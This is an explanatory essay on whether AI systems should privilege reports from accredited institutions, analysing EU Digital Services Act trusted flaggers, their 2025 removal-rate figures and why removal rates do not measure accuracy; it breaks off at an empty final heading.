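# Should AI Systems Give Extra Weight to Reports and Requests from Accredited Institutions?

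## What privileged weight is, and how EU law grants it

Regulators, police forces, child-protection hotlines and consumer groups write to the companies that run online services to report illegal material or make requests. Some of these senders are accredited institutions, which means that an outside body has checked and certified their competence in a stated field. Certification can carry a legal privilege in the European Union, where Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation on online intermediaries, requires online platforms to give priority to messages from certified organisations, called "trusted flaggers". AI systems can receive messages from the same institutions. These systems include assistants, which answer questions in conversation, and agents, which also take actions such as reading mail, paying bills or changing records. Whether AI systems and the companies that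 build them should grant institutions a comparable privilege depends on what the privilege consists of, and it comes in several strengths.

Three invented senders illustrate the differences. A child-protection hotline has found a picture of child abuse, a financial regulator has found a firm that sells investments without a licence, and a police force is investigating a fraud. Each writes to a large social media platform and to an AI agent that works for a furniture retailer. The platform hosts the picture in a public post, the firm's page and the suspect's account. The agent can delete customers' review photos, pay suppliers and look up orders. The hotline tells the agent that a review photo shows child abuse and should be deleted. The regulator tells it that a company on the retailer's payment list has no licence and that it should stop the next transfer. The police force asks it for a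 customer's address and order history.

### Reports and requests

The hotline's message contains a report and a request. "This photo shows the abuse of a child" is a report, which is a claim that something is the case, offered as a reason to act. "Delete it" is a request, which calls for an action, information or access. A report should be judged on whether it is true, and the sender's expertise and past accuracy are directly relevant to that. A request raises other issues, such as whether the sender has a right to what it asks for and whether the action is appropriate given the facts.

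If the hotline's report is true, almost nobody would dispute its request. The regulator's report may be true without justifying its request. The company may have no licence to sell investments, but the transfer may still be the retailer's overdue payment for forty chairs. The police message is almost entirely a request. Even a perfect record of getting facts right doesn't entitle a police force to a stranger's home address. That depends on its legal powers and on proof that the message came from the police.

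Some requests are legally binding. Under Articles 9 and 10 of the Act, national courts and administrative authorities can send a provider an order to act against specific illegal content or to provide information about a specific user. The order must state its legal basis, identify the issuing authority and explain the options for redress. The duty to comply comes from the EU or national law behind the order, while the Act regulates the order's form and requires the provider to report what it did. A company that receives a valid order obeys or contests it, and its trust in the sender matters little. The privileges discussed here apply to reports and requests that are not orders.

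### The grades of privilege

A receiver can favour an institution's message to very different degrees. The table applies each grade to the hotline's message about the review photo.

| Grade | What the agent does | If the hotline is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Deals with the message before others, then judges it by the usual standard | Other messages waited for nothing |
| Evidential weight | Raises its estimate that the photo is illegal, alongside whatever else it knows | A doubtful photo may tip over into deletion |
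| Deference | Deletes the photo unless there is a clear reason not to | The error stands unless it is obvious |
| Automatic execution | Deletes the photo with no check at all | The error always takes effect |

In theory, priority differs in kind from the grades below it, because it changes when the receiver decides but not the outcome. But EDRi, the European digital rights network, argues in its guide for regulators, *How to protect fundamental rights when appointing Trusted Flaggers*, that any legal duty to act quickly also creates a risk of less thorough assessment. A reviewer with two minutes to assess a hotline's notice may simply accept it, so a rule about speed can unintentionally produce deference.

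Access to restricted help does not fit on this scale. Suppose the police force asks an AI assistant to take apart a piece of malicious software, a task the assistant declines for the general public. The police force has made no claim for the assistant to believe or doubt. The privilege would be getting a service that others do not get, and it depends on who is asking and for what purpose. A developer could sensibly give an institution this access without giving its reports extra weight, or do the reverse.

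### Whose instructions an AI system follows

An AI system acts on behalf of its principals, the parties whose instructions it should follow. These are normally the developer that trained it, the business that deploys it and the user who works with it. The retailer and the company that built the underlying model are therefore principals of the retailer's agent, but the hotline, the regulator and the police force are not. Their messages arrive in the same inbox as invoices and attempted frauds. An instruction in any of these messages is information about what the sender wants, and the agent has no duty to carry it out, however reputable the sender. An institution is a principal of any agent it deploys itself. The retailer could also tell its agent to follow the regulator on a given matter, or the institution could serve a legal order on the retailer or the developer, who would then change the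 agent's instructions. Otherwise, the agent should give the hotline's message extra weight only if one of its principals wants it to.

### How Article 22 works

The platform's position is different because the legislator has decided the matter. Article 22 is short and depends heavily on the articles around it. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) reproduces them all.

**Application.** An organisation applies to the Digital Services Coordinator of the member state where it is established. The coordinator is the national authority that supervises and enforces the Act, which in Ireland is the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025). Article 22 allows "any entity" to apply, though EDRi reads the preamble as excluding individuals. The preamble's examples of suitable candidates are the units of national police forces and of Europol that refer online content to platforms, the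 hotlines of the INHOPE network, and industry associations. EDRi points out that being one of these examples does not entitle an organisation to the status.

Under Article 22(2), the applicant must show that it has "particular expertise and competence" in detecting, identifying and notifying illegal content, that it is independent of every provider of online platforms, and that it submits its notices diligently, accurately and objectively. Article 22(2) does not require independence from governments, funders or industries.

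Once a coordinator grants the status, it applies across the EU and to every platform within the scope of Article 22, wherever the platform has its seat, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. A platform in Dublin must, without being asked for its consent, give priority to notices from a hotline that the Finnish coordinator approved.

**Field.** The privilege covers only notices within the flagger's designated area of expertise. In the Commission's list, the Central Bank of Ireland has one field, scams and fraud. The hotline of ECPAT Sweden has the protection of minors, and the French branch of the animal charity IFAW has animal welfare. The French child-protection association e-Enfance has eight fields, from cyber violence to illegal products. If the Central Bank of Ireland reported a racist post, the platform could treat the notice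 like one from any member of the public.

**Notice.** Trusted flaggers use the same channel as everyone else. Article 16 obliges all hosting services, meaning services that store information at a user's request, to let any person or organisation notify them electronically of specific illegal items. The provider must make it easy to include four elements:

- a substantiated explanation of why the item is illegal;
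- its exact location, such as the web address;
- the sender's name and email address, which the sender may leave out where the notice concerns certain sexual offences against children;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

All four items on the list support a claim. They do not include the action the sender wants, so a notice under the Act is almost purely a report, and the provider decides how to respond.

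Article 22 requires platforms to set up their technology and organisation so that trusted flaggers' notices "are given priority and are processed and decided upon without undue delay". It sets no deadline in hours or days. It also does not lower the standard for decisions, because trusted flaggers' notices are still Article 16 notices, which providers must decide on in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner.

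**Decision.** The platform then decides for itself whether to remove the item, block access to it, make it less visible, suspend the account behind it or do nothing. It can base a restriction on the law or on its own terms and conditions, so removal figures can include posts that the platform never found to be illegal. It must tell the notifier what it decided and mention any automated means it used.

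If the platform restricts the item, Article 17 requires it to give the user who posted it a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the kind of restriction and its duration, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to contest it. Where relevant, the platform must also say whether it acted on a notice, but it names the notifier only "where strictly necessary". A user may therefore learn that a notice led to the removal without learning that it came from a trusted flagger. The duty does not apply when the platform has no contact details for the user, or when the item is deceptive high-volume commercial content.

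**Complaint.** Under Article 20, the user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. The notifier can also complain, so the hotline can use this route if the platform leaves the picture up. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not leave it to software alone. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its original decision without undue delay. These channels can still be hard to find. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes Meta's promise to provide easily accessible notice and complaint systems on Facebook and Instagram.

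**Out-of-court dispute.** Either side can also take the matter to a dispute settlement body that a Digital Services Coordinator has certified as impartial and expert. Under Article 21, the body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The decision is not binding, and either side can still go to court at any stage.

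Trusted flaggers must publish a yearly report on their notices and what platforms did with them, and the coordinator can suspend or revoke their status.

If the hotline in the example holds the status for the protection of minors and the regulator holds it for financial scams, the platform must handle their notices before others. The police force can send an ordinary notice, like anyone else, or seek an order. Its notice gets no priority under Article 22 because no law enforcement body currently has the status, although the Act would allow it.

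### Priority and nothing stronger

Article 22 grants the lowest of the four grades. As Jahangir (2026) notes in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*, a trusted flagger cannot order a removal, and platforms remain responsible for assessing notices and deciding what to do. The Act contains no presumption that a trusted flagger is right. A platform that reads the hotline's notice first, examines the picture and leaves it up for good reasons has complied with Article 22.

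The European Commission justifies the priority given to trusted flaggers' notices by saying that it expects them to be more accurate than an average user's. If that is correct, it would also support giving the notices more weight as evidence, but the law does not require platforms to do so. A platform may choose to treat a flagger's good record as a reason to believe its next notice, but it must still decide diligently and objectively.

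The pressure to remove content comes from other parts of the Act. Article 6 exempts a hosting service from liability for what its users store, as long as it does not know of illegal content, or acts expeditiously once it does. Under Article 16(3), a notice gives the service that knowledge if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. The service then risks liability if it leaves the item up. This rule is the same for trusted flaggers and members of the public. But an experienced hotline writes better notices than an angry user and presumably meets the test more often, so it has more influence in practice, even though its only formal privilege is priority handling.

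EDRi goes further where the sender is a police force. It argues that platforms are formally free to refuse, but that they face few or no consequences for a wrongful removal, while objecting to the police can bring political and public trouble. This argument from incentives is plausible, though it shows no more than a tendency. It has little to do with the wording of Article 22, because a platform that fears the sender will defer whether or not a statute gives that sender priority.

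The privilege also applies to very few notices. In its comments on the Commission's draft guidelines, the consumer group Euroconsumers (2026) says that trusted flaggers send around 0.1 per cent of the notices received by very large online platforms, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

### From YouTube's scheme to ninety trusted flaggers

YouTube introduced the trusted flagger many years before the EU adopted the concept, according to *Digital Services Act*, an article from the German technology site heise online. The motive was that providers fear a flood of unjustified complaints, and a channel for experienced informants helps them find the serious ones.

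Under YouTube's scheme, the platform chooses its flaggers and can drop them. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Digital Services Act* identifies this as the major difference from the Act, which gives the choice to the national coordinator. A 2018 EU recommendation still followed the older model, defining a trusted flagger as a person or entity that a hosting provider considered to have particular expertise. Since the Act, a public authority checks the organisation against published conditions, and the platform must accept the result.

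Voluntary schemes have continued alongside the Act's mechanism. The European Commission's *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism* (2026), released on 29 May, covers the mechanism's first years and draws on desk research and interviews. Its researchers counted 47 voluntary schemes, of which online platforms ran 31, civil society organisations 12 and governmental organisations four, according to Radel-Cormann's *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (2026). YouTube's Priority Flagger Program and Meta's Trusted Partner Programme accept organisations with expertise in any policy area. Snapchat and the French gaming site JeuxVideo.com also have schemes. The schemes most often covered intellectual property, cyber violence, the protection of minors and violence against women online. They often admitted organisations based on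 reputation, a much looser test than the Act's three conditions.

Official accreditation began slowly. Tech Policy Press thought it reasonable to expect thousands of eligible entities, given 27 member states and a list of 60 areas of illegal content drawn up by a group of coordinators, but found an "astonishingly short" list. By late May 2026 more than 70 entities had been accredited. On 6 November 2026 there were 90, in 22 member states, according to the Commission figures that Jahangir cites. They include child-protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations, copyright holders and private anti-piracy firms. A handful are public bodies, including financial supervisors in Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal, so the invented hotline and regulator both have real counterparts.

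All 90 received their status without final EU guidance on how to award it. Article 22(8) requires the Commission to issue guidelines where necessary, and in March 2025 a Commission official promised them by the end of that year. They were already late because of their complexity and the need for coordination, Brandstätter reported in *Trusted flagger guidance under EU Digital Services Act to be ready* (2025). The draft came out on 29 May 2026, together with the study. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026) is meant to help platforms and coordinators with the award, suspension and revocation of the status, and to interpret the remaining duties, including the technical and organisational measures platforms must take for priority handling. The consultation closed on 10 July, after an extension, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback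 on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026) scheduled adoption for the second half of 2026.

The guidelines on trusted flaggers were still a draft on 18 November 2026. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), where the national coordinators meet, convened the next day. Its summary of the meeting covers online scams, the work plan for 2027, the guidelines on elections and a protocol for incidents, but does not mention trusted flaggers. The guidelines on trusted flaggers will not be binding even in final form. They will give the Commission's interpretation of Article 22, and coordinators and platforms will decide how closely to follow it.

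### Which AI services Article 22 reaches

Article 22 applies to "providers of online platforms", so whether it covers an AI service depends mostly on the definition of a platform. A platform stores information that its users provide and, at their request, disseminates it to the public, meaning a potentially unlimited number of people. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) adds that a group does not count as the public if a person decides whom to let in. A service is also not a platform if publication is only a minor and purely ancillary feature that users could not use without the main service. The preamble gives the comments section of an online newspaper as an example.

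An ordinary conversation with an AI assistant fails this test because the answer goes to the user, not to the public. The definition also refers to information that users provide, whereas the assistant's answer comes from the provider's own model. An AI company that stores chats or files at a user's request may well be a hosting service. It would then have to accept notices from anyone under Article 16, but would have no duty to put trusted flaggers first.

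A website where people publish AI-made pictures or songs in an open gallery looks much more like a platform. If the gallery is more than an accessory, Article 22 applies to it as it does to any photo-sharing site, unless the provider is a micro or small enterprise, which Article 19 exempts. Article 22 also applies to social networks for AI-made posts, because the rule depends on publication, not on how a user produced the material. The furniture retailer's review photos are probably an accessory to its furniture sales. In that case, the retailer would not be a platform, and its agent could leave the hotline's message in the queue without breaching Article 22.

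On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It designated Reddit and Roblox very large online platforms the same day. ChatGPT's designation does not require OpenAI to give trusted flaggers priority, because Article 22 is in a section for platforms and the Act defines search engines separately. By January 2027 OpenAI must meet additional obligations, including assessing and reducing the risks that its service creates through the spread of illegal content.

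The designation also leaves part of ChatGPT's own status unsettled. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", because the chat function does not necessarily search the web. Its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its EU user base. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment, and they leave open whether the Commission will ever designate it separately. Even if that argument succeeds, Article 22 would still not apply to private conversations, because including them in a risk assessment does not make them publications.

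For most assistants and agents, then, a privilege for institutions would have to begin with a company's own decision, as YouTube's did. The Act permits this, since the European Commission expressly allows voluntary schemes to continue and new ones to start. The company would also have to do the work that a coordinator does for platforms, starting with choosing which hotlines and regulators to admit.

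## How often accredited reports are right

A company that wants to give extra weight to certain institutions' reports needs to know their precision, the share of reported items that were in fact illegal. Trusted flaggers are the natural source of evidence because they have to publish yearly figures on their notices. But these figures give the removal rate, the share of reported items that the platform took down or restricted. The removal rate can differ greatly from the precision, and the 2025 figures are detailed enough to show why.

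### The flaggers' own figures

Eight flaggers from four countries illustrate the range. REspect! im Netz's *Ergebnisse der Tätigkeit als Trusted Flagger im Jahr 2025* covers the first year of notices from a public reporting service for online hate, run by a German youth foundation. The German coordinator certified HateAid, a Berlin organisation that supports victims of online abuse, on 2 June, and HateAid's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) covers the following seven months. The federation of German consumer organisations reported fake shops, false health claims and unsafe products, according to vzbv's *Trusted flagger* (2026). Table.Media's *Trusted Flagger* (2026) gives the total as 60 items.

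Rat auf Draht, Austria's emergency helpline for children, published *Trusted Flagger 2025*. ÖIAT, a Vienna institute that advises people on online fraud and personal rights, published *Trusted Flagger Jahresbericht 2025* (2026). The French figures come from *Transparency Report 2025* by e-Enfance, the child-protection association behind the helpline 3018, and *Rapport de Transparence 2025* (2026) by Point de Contact, an association that checks material the public sends in. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian think tank that searches Meta's public advertising library for scams, published *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work*.

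| Flagger | Field | Notices | Removal rate | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debunk.org | Scam advertising on Meta's services | 1,468 | 99.8% | 75.4 hours on average |
| Point de Contact | Child protection, sexual violence, illegal speech, dignity, identity | 29,640 | 97% | – |
| Rat auf Draht | Protection of minors | 64 | 84% | TikTok: 22 of 24 within 48 hours |
| REspect! im Netz | Hate speech, terrorist propaganda, violence | 1,576 | 80% | X: about an hour or less; Meta: one day to two weeks |
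| e-Enfance | Protection of minors | 1,946 | 67% on nine services | A few hours to several weeks |
| HateAid | Illegal speech, intimate images, bullying and others | 420 | 64.5% | Facebook: 73% within 24 hours |
| vzbv | Consumer protection | 60 | About 50% | Sometimes slow, sometimes no reply |
| ÖIAT | Personal rights, copyright, online fraud | 164, on 456 items | 45% of items | Mostly within 48 hours |

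The unit differs from row to row. ÖIAT's rate is per link, and it put several links in one notice where the platform allowed it. Debunk.org's rate is per report, with 1,465 of 1,468 decisions in its favor. Those reports covered 26,255 Facebook pages, about 18 per report. The rate for e-Enfance combines the nine services for which it gives both counts, with 1,239 removals out of 1,841 notices. Averages also obscure wide variation. Debunk.org's weekly mean response time ranged from 7.4 hours to 332.8 hours, almost two weeks.

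Some of the numbers contain errors that an outside auditor would probably have caught. e-Enfance reports 34 removals from 63 notices to Google's Blogger, which is 54 per cent, but gives the rate as 70 per cent. HateAid says in one place that 72 per cent of notices led to a decision, and in another that 75 per cent did. There is a larger discrepancy over TikTok, whose transparency report for the first half of 2025 lists 82 reports from trusted flaggers. e-Enfance alone counts 1,021 notices to TikTok over the whole year, and REspect! counts another 163. Either nearly all of these arrived after June, or TikTok's count leaves out many notices that the flaggers include in theirs.

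The best sign of quality in these reports is how much material the flaggers refuse to pass on. Rat auf Draht received 174 submissions from the public. It judged 73 of them lawful, could not check 24, found 13 already gone and forwarded 64. REspect! received 21,813 and considered 4,677 criminal. Point de Contact (2026) says in its press release that it processed 79,691 submissions and judged 45,086 items illegal. Depending on the flagger, between 43 and 79 per cent of submissions did not pass this legal check. This supports the Commission's expectation that trusted flaggers' notices are more accurate than an average user's, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining notices are right.

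The effort behind a notice also varies. Staff at e-Enfance spend 60 to 75 minutes on a case, including talking with the caller and discussing the case as a team. Point de Contact had four lawyers for its 79,691 submissions in a year, or about 20,000 each. An image of child abuse takes little time to recognise, so this pace alone does not prove carelessness, but it would be worrying for defamation.

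### One flagger by offence and platform

REspect! publishes an unusually detailed breakdown of its notices. Its own lawyers assess each submission and send the apparently criminal ones to the Federal Criminal Police Office. REspect! notifies the platform only if the police confirm an initial suspicion and the item is still online. In German law, an initial suspicion means there are enough facts to open an investigation, a much lower bar than a conviction. In 2025 the platforms removed or restricted 1,268 of the 1,576 items it reported, refused to act on 292 and did not answer about 16.

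| Offence | Notices | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Using symbols of banned organisations | 939 | 82% |
| Incitement to hatred | 421 | 85% |
| Rewarding or approving of crimes | 119 | 73% |
| Insulting or defaming politicians | 87 | 51% |

The other ten notices concerned three rarer offences. A moderator can recognise a swastika at a glance and then only has to rule out exceptions such as teaching or art. With an insult to a politician, the moderator must judge how much abuse free speech protects in a political quarrel. The low rate for insults could mean that REspect! and the police were wrong more often, or that platforms hesitate to remove criticism of the powerful, and the percentages fit both explanations equally well.

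The results also differ between platforms. TikTok removed 94 per cent of the 163 items that REspect! reported, Instagram 91 per cent of 112, Facebook 84 per cent of 550 and X 73 per cent of 671. Reddit refused all seven notices and Telegram ignored all fifteen. The mix of offences may have differed between platforms, but the same lawyers and the same police office had checked every item, so it is hard to believe that REspect!'s accuracy varied this much. Much of the spread must come from differences in how the platforms handled the reports.

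YouTube, an even clearer case, removed 33 of the 34 items that REspect! reported but only 18 of the 52 that e-Enfance reported, or about 35 per cent. In a separate test of how very large platforms apply the Act, HateAid (2025) found that YouTube consistently removed only about a third of reported content. HateAid says the test ran from April 2024 to July 2025, so the organisation was not a trusted flagger for most of it. It also saw removals of illegal content on Facebook and Instagram fall markedly in early 2025. A notifier's removal rate can therefore drop without any change in its accuracy.

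### Why a removal rate is not precision

A little algebra makes the problem exact. Let q be the share of a flagger's notices that are correct, meaning that the reported item really is illegal. Let a be the share of correct notices on which the platform removes the item, and b the share of incorrect notices on which it does so. Then:

removal rate = qa + (1 − q)b

The term qa represents the illegal items that the platform removes, and (1 − q)b represents the lawful items that it removes (over-removal). Precision is q alone. The flaggers publish the left-hand side of the equation, but q, a and b on the right-hand side are all unknown.

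A removal rate of 80 per cent, like REspect!'s, therefore fits very different situations. The table works out three of them for 2,000 notices.

| q | a | b | Illegal items removed | Lawful items removed | All removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1,575 | 25 | 1,600 (80%) |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 1,360 | 240 | 1,600 (80%) |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 820 | 780 | 1,600 (80%) |

With q = 0.875, the flagger is accurate, the platform is careful, and 25 people lose a lawful post. With q = 0.8, the flagger is only slightly less accurate, but the platform removes most of the posts it flags by mistake, and 240 people lose a lawful post. With q = 0.5, half the flagger's notices are wrong, and the platform hardly distinguishes good notices from bad ones. Nobody who knows REspect!'s procedure would guess that half its notices are wrong, but they would be judging from the procedure and not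 from the 80 per cent figure.

Solving for q gives q = (removal rate − b) / (a − b). The formula cannot be used if a and b are equal, because the platform then removes items at the same rate whether or not the notice is correct. If b is lower than the removal rate, precision is at its minimum when a = 1, meaning that the platform removes every illegal item the flagger reports. At a removal rate of 80 per cent, at least 78 per cent of the notices are correct if the platform accepts one in ten incorrect notices, and at least 50 per cent are correct if it accepts six in ten.

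How well a removal rate measures accuracy therefore depends on b, the platform's willingness to remove a lawful item because a flagger complained about it. The documented wrongful removals prove that b is above zero, but they don't measure it. Deference raises b, and a platform that simply obeys a flagger has a removal rate of 100 per cent, whatever the flagger's precision. Privileged treatment can thus make the removal rate unreliable as evidence that flaggers deserve the privilege. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it counted its own system's compliance as proof of an institution's accuracy. Debunk.org takes its 99.8 per cent as proof of "a consistently high level of accuracy". The scams it describes make that believable, but Meta would have produced the same percentage by approving nearly every report unread.

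### Notices without an answer

The formula assumes that the platform decides on every notice, but often it doesn't. Of HateAid's 420 notices, 271 led to a removal and 28 to a refusal. In 107 cases the platform never communicated a decision, and in 14 it told HateAid that it could not reach one. Removals therefore made up 64.5 per cent of all notices, but 91 per cent of the 299 that ended in a removal or refusal.

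Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 64.5 per cent is the relevant figure for a victim who wants a picture taken down. The 91 per cent is a better estimate of how often platforms agree with HateAid when they examine its notices, but using it this way assumes that the undecided cases resemble the decided ones. Without that assumption, the rate of agreement could be anywhere from 64.5 to 93.3 per cent if the platforms had decided every notice.

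HateAid sent pornography sites 103 notices about nonconsensual intimate images or sexual deepfakes. The sites did not answer 86 of them. In the 16 cases where they replied, they removed 15 items. The 86 unanswered notices are not evidence that HateAid misjudged the images.

Reporting forms also cause failures. TikTok allows a trusted flagger 400 characters to explain why an item is illegal, and YouTube allows 200, which is barely enough to describe a post, let alone apply a statute to it. In some of the 14 non-decisions, the platform said HateAid's reasons were not clear enough, even though it limits their length. YouTube's form for trusted flaggers also accepts only videos and channels, so HateAid had to report comments through the form for the general public.

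### Easy cases

Flaggers choose what to report, and their removal rates depend heavily on that choice. Point de Contact's 97 per cent removal rate is the best example, because child protection accounted for 27,491 of its 29,640 notices. Better Internet for Kids gives a removal rate of 99.88 per cent for those notices. INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026) gives a rate of 64 per cent for intimate images shared without consent. A picture generally doesn't show whether the adults in it consented, so the platform has to rely on what someone tells it.

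One recipient, the French hosting company OVHcloud, also accounts for most of the notices. Without it, Point de Contact's removal rate drops from 97 to 73 per cent. Since only 840 items stayed online altogether, these figures imply that OVHcloud received roughly 26,500 of the notices and removed almost everything. Point de Contact points out that the duty of priority binds online platforms and not plain hosting services, so most of the removals probably came from a company that had no duty to prioritise its notices.

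An organisation's choice of what to report can also lower its removal rate. REspect! reports only what is still online after the police have finished their check, when the platform's filters and other users have already had a chance to catch the obvious material. ÖIAT reports many pictures that violate a person's right to their own image, a judgement that requires weighing interests. Instagram and TikTok left most of ÖIAT's items up, and ÖIAT accepts that such pictures are often not obviously illegal. It found that platforms remove links to phishing sites, which steal passwords, much more reliably. ÖIAT's 45 per cent may well reflect harder cases rather than poorer work.

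Platforms can respond differently even to similar reports. Meta accepted nearly all of Debunk.org's reports about scam advertisers on its services. ÖIAT also reported fraudulent advertisements to Facebook, but it often waited more than three weeks, and Facebook mostly kept the advertisements up when a single notice listed several of them. ÖIAT adds that platforms tend to keep profiles used for crimes such as blackmail with nude pictures, since the profile itself may contain nothing illegal. Yet Instagram removed all 17 profiles that Rat auf Draht reported, 16 of which were reported for that kind of blackmail. The form of the notice, the evidence attached and the platform staff handling it that day may all affect the outcome.

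If coordinators or AI companies judged flaggers by their removal rates, flaggers would have a reason to report swastikas and skip insults that are difficult to judge. Their removal rates would rise, but their reports would become less useful.

### House rules in place of law

A removal doesn't show that the platform considered the item illegal. According to ÖIAT, some platforms seem to check a reported item against their own terms first, and delete it everywhere if it breaks them. If it doesn't, they check it against the law of the flagger's country, and if it is illegal there, they block it only in that country. ÖIAT objects that this order conflicts with the duty to decide without undue delay.

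HateAid reports only content that its lawyers consider illegal under German law, but platforms justified 203 of the 271 removals by their house rules. They blocked another 51 items in Germany only, and gave no recognisable ground for the remaining 17. Facebook cited house rules for 169 of its 172 removals. HateAid writes that the platforms classed all 271 items as illegal, but its breakdown clearly supports this only for the 51 blocked in Germany, which are 12 per cent of its notices.

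The other removals don't count against HateAid, because about half its notices concerned insults, and a vicious insult usually breaks both German law and Facebook's rules. But a removal under Facebook's rules is weak evidence that a post was illegal, especially where those rules are stricter than the law. This matters even more for Debunk.org, which set out to find pages that violate Meta's Community Standards, so its success rate mainly measures how well it applies Meta's rules.

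Some reports do not claim that content is illegal. In November 2025 a user complained to the French helpline that Wikipedia illustrates its articles on sexual practices without a warning for children. According to e-Enfance (2026), its staff wrote to Wikipedia that an encyclopedia's pictures are not automatically pornography under criminal law and that illegality could not be presumed. They relied instead on platforms' general duty to protect minors, and criticised the lack of a simple reporting button. The letter may be sensible, but no decision by Wikipedia could show that e-Enfance had correctly identified illegal content, because e-Enfance had not said the content was illegal.

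### Expert channels and ordinary users

Comparing removal rates for experts and ordinary users might be more informative than removal rates alone. The Slovak organisation digiQ attempted this for hate speech by reporting posts it considered illegal through the special channels that platforms keep for expert organisations, and through the ordinary Article 16 forms. It recorded whether the platform removed each post and how long the assessment took. The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH) presents the results in *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. Platforms removed over 85 per cent of the illegal content reported through the expert channels. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess a post reported through the ordinary form. TikTok took half an hour, but left nearly 80 per cent of the posts online.

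An earlier digiQ test used only ordinary notices. According to INACH's *DigiQ's Report on Notice and Action mechanism*, Facebook removed 6.1 per cent of the reported posts and Instagram removed 12.1 per cent, and neither platform reviewed any of them within 24 hours.

The large gap between the channels is not a gap in accuracy. digiQ selected the posts for both channels, so even its "ordinary" notices were expert notices, sent without accredited status. If the two sets of posts were alike, q was the same for both, and the difference must come from a and b, which describe the platform's behaviour. That would be strong evidence that the channel matters. However, INACH's summary omits how many posts there were and how digiQ divided them, so it is uncertain whether the sets were alike.

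A larger test suggests the opposite. Between 3 November and 12 December 2025, organisations from many EU countries reported more than 2,000 cases of suspected hate speech in a test that the Commission organised and INACH coordinated. They reported either as normal users or through platforms' voluntary "trusted partner" channels, which are separate from the status under Article 22. The published rates exclude digiQ's data.

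| Platform | Removed after ordinary notices | Removed after partner notices |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| X | 53% | 52.6% |
| Facebook | 60.4% | 35.5% |
| Instagram | 39.2% | 17.4% |
| YouTube | 26.9% | No figure |

On Facebook and Instagram, the privileged channel did much worse. INACH warns that the mixture of channels makes the results hard to compare. Organisations used different channels, in different languages, for different posts. If some used the privileged channel only after the platform had refused a report made through the ordinary form, that channel would have received posts the platform had already decided to keep. Language clearly had an effect, since platforms removed no reported text or video in Maltese, even when the notifiers supplied a translation.

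Platforms attribute low removal rates to errors in the notices and disagreements over the content. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) reports that all the monitored platforms except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors. The Commission attributes many of the errors to notifiers who used the wrong reporting channel, so a notice can fail even when its claim about the post is true. In the disputed cases, an expert and a platform looked at the same post and disagreed. Using removal rates to measure the accuracy of reports assumes that the platform was right each time.

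*Online Hate Moderation* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that platforms together removed 60.6 per cent of the content reported in this exercise, compared with about 64 per cent in 2022. The Commission considers the two years' results incomparable because the method has changed.

### Re-judging the notices themselves

Measuring precision directly requires someone other than the flagger or the platform to take a random sample of notices and decide whether each item was illegal. None of the removal rates for 2025 is based on such a test.

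Copyright provides an older model. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) took a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests in a public archive, almost all of them sent to Google's web search, and compared the work each sender claimed to protect with the material the sender wanted removed. The two clearly did not match in about 4 per cent of requests. More than a quarter of requests had features that raised questions about their validity, such as a possible fair use defence or a poor description of the work. Most of the senders were professionals who filed such requests in bulk, so experience had not prevented the errors.

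The audit is valuable because the researchers examined the requests themselves instead of relying on Google's decisions. The same method could work for trusted flaggers, but it would be harder than checking whether two songs match, because competent lawyers can disagree about whether an insult to a minister is criminal. An auditor would need several lawyers per item and would have to report how often they disagreed with one another and with the flagger. The result would be a range for precision, which would be wider for reports of insults than for reports of swastikas.

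REspect! already has part of the necessary data. The police office gives a second legal opinion on every item that REspect!'s lawyers consider criminal, and the share it rejects would be a direct but imperfect measure of the lawyers' accuracy. REspect! publishes that it forwarded 4,677 items and later sent 1,576 notices, but the difference includes both items for which the police had not confirmed a suspicion by the end of the year and items that had already disappeared from the internet. Reporting the two separately would take little work, and outsiders would learn more from it than from the 80 per cent figure.

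Dispute settlement bodies provide a check on platforms that refuse to act. Euronews (2026) reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned most of the decisions it reviewed to leave up potential hate speech: 83 per cent for TikTok, 74 for Instagram, 61 for Facebook and 58 for YouTube. A platform's refusal is evidently poor proof that the notifier was wrong. The platforms' internal complaint systems are much less likely to reverse a refusal. HateAid complained about 13 refusals and got two items removed. But people appeal the decisions they find most outrageous, and trusted flaggers need not have reported the posts in the Appeals Centre's cases. The cases Euronews describes also include breaches of the platforms' own rules, so the overturned decisions don't directly measure how much of the content was illegal.

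## How far a report should move a decision

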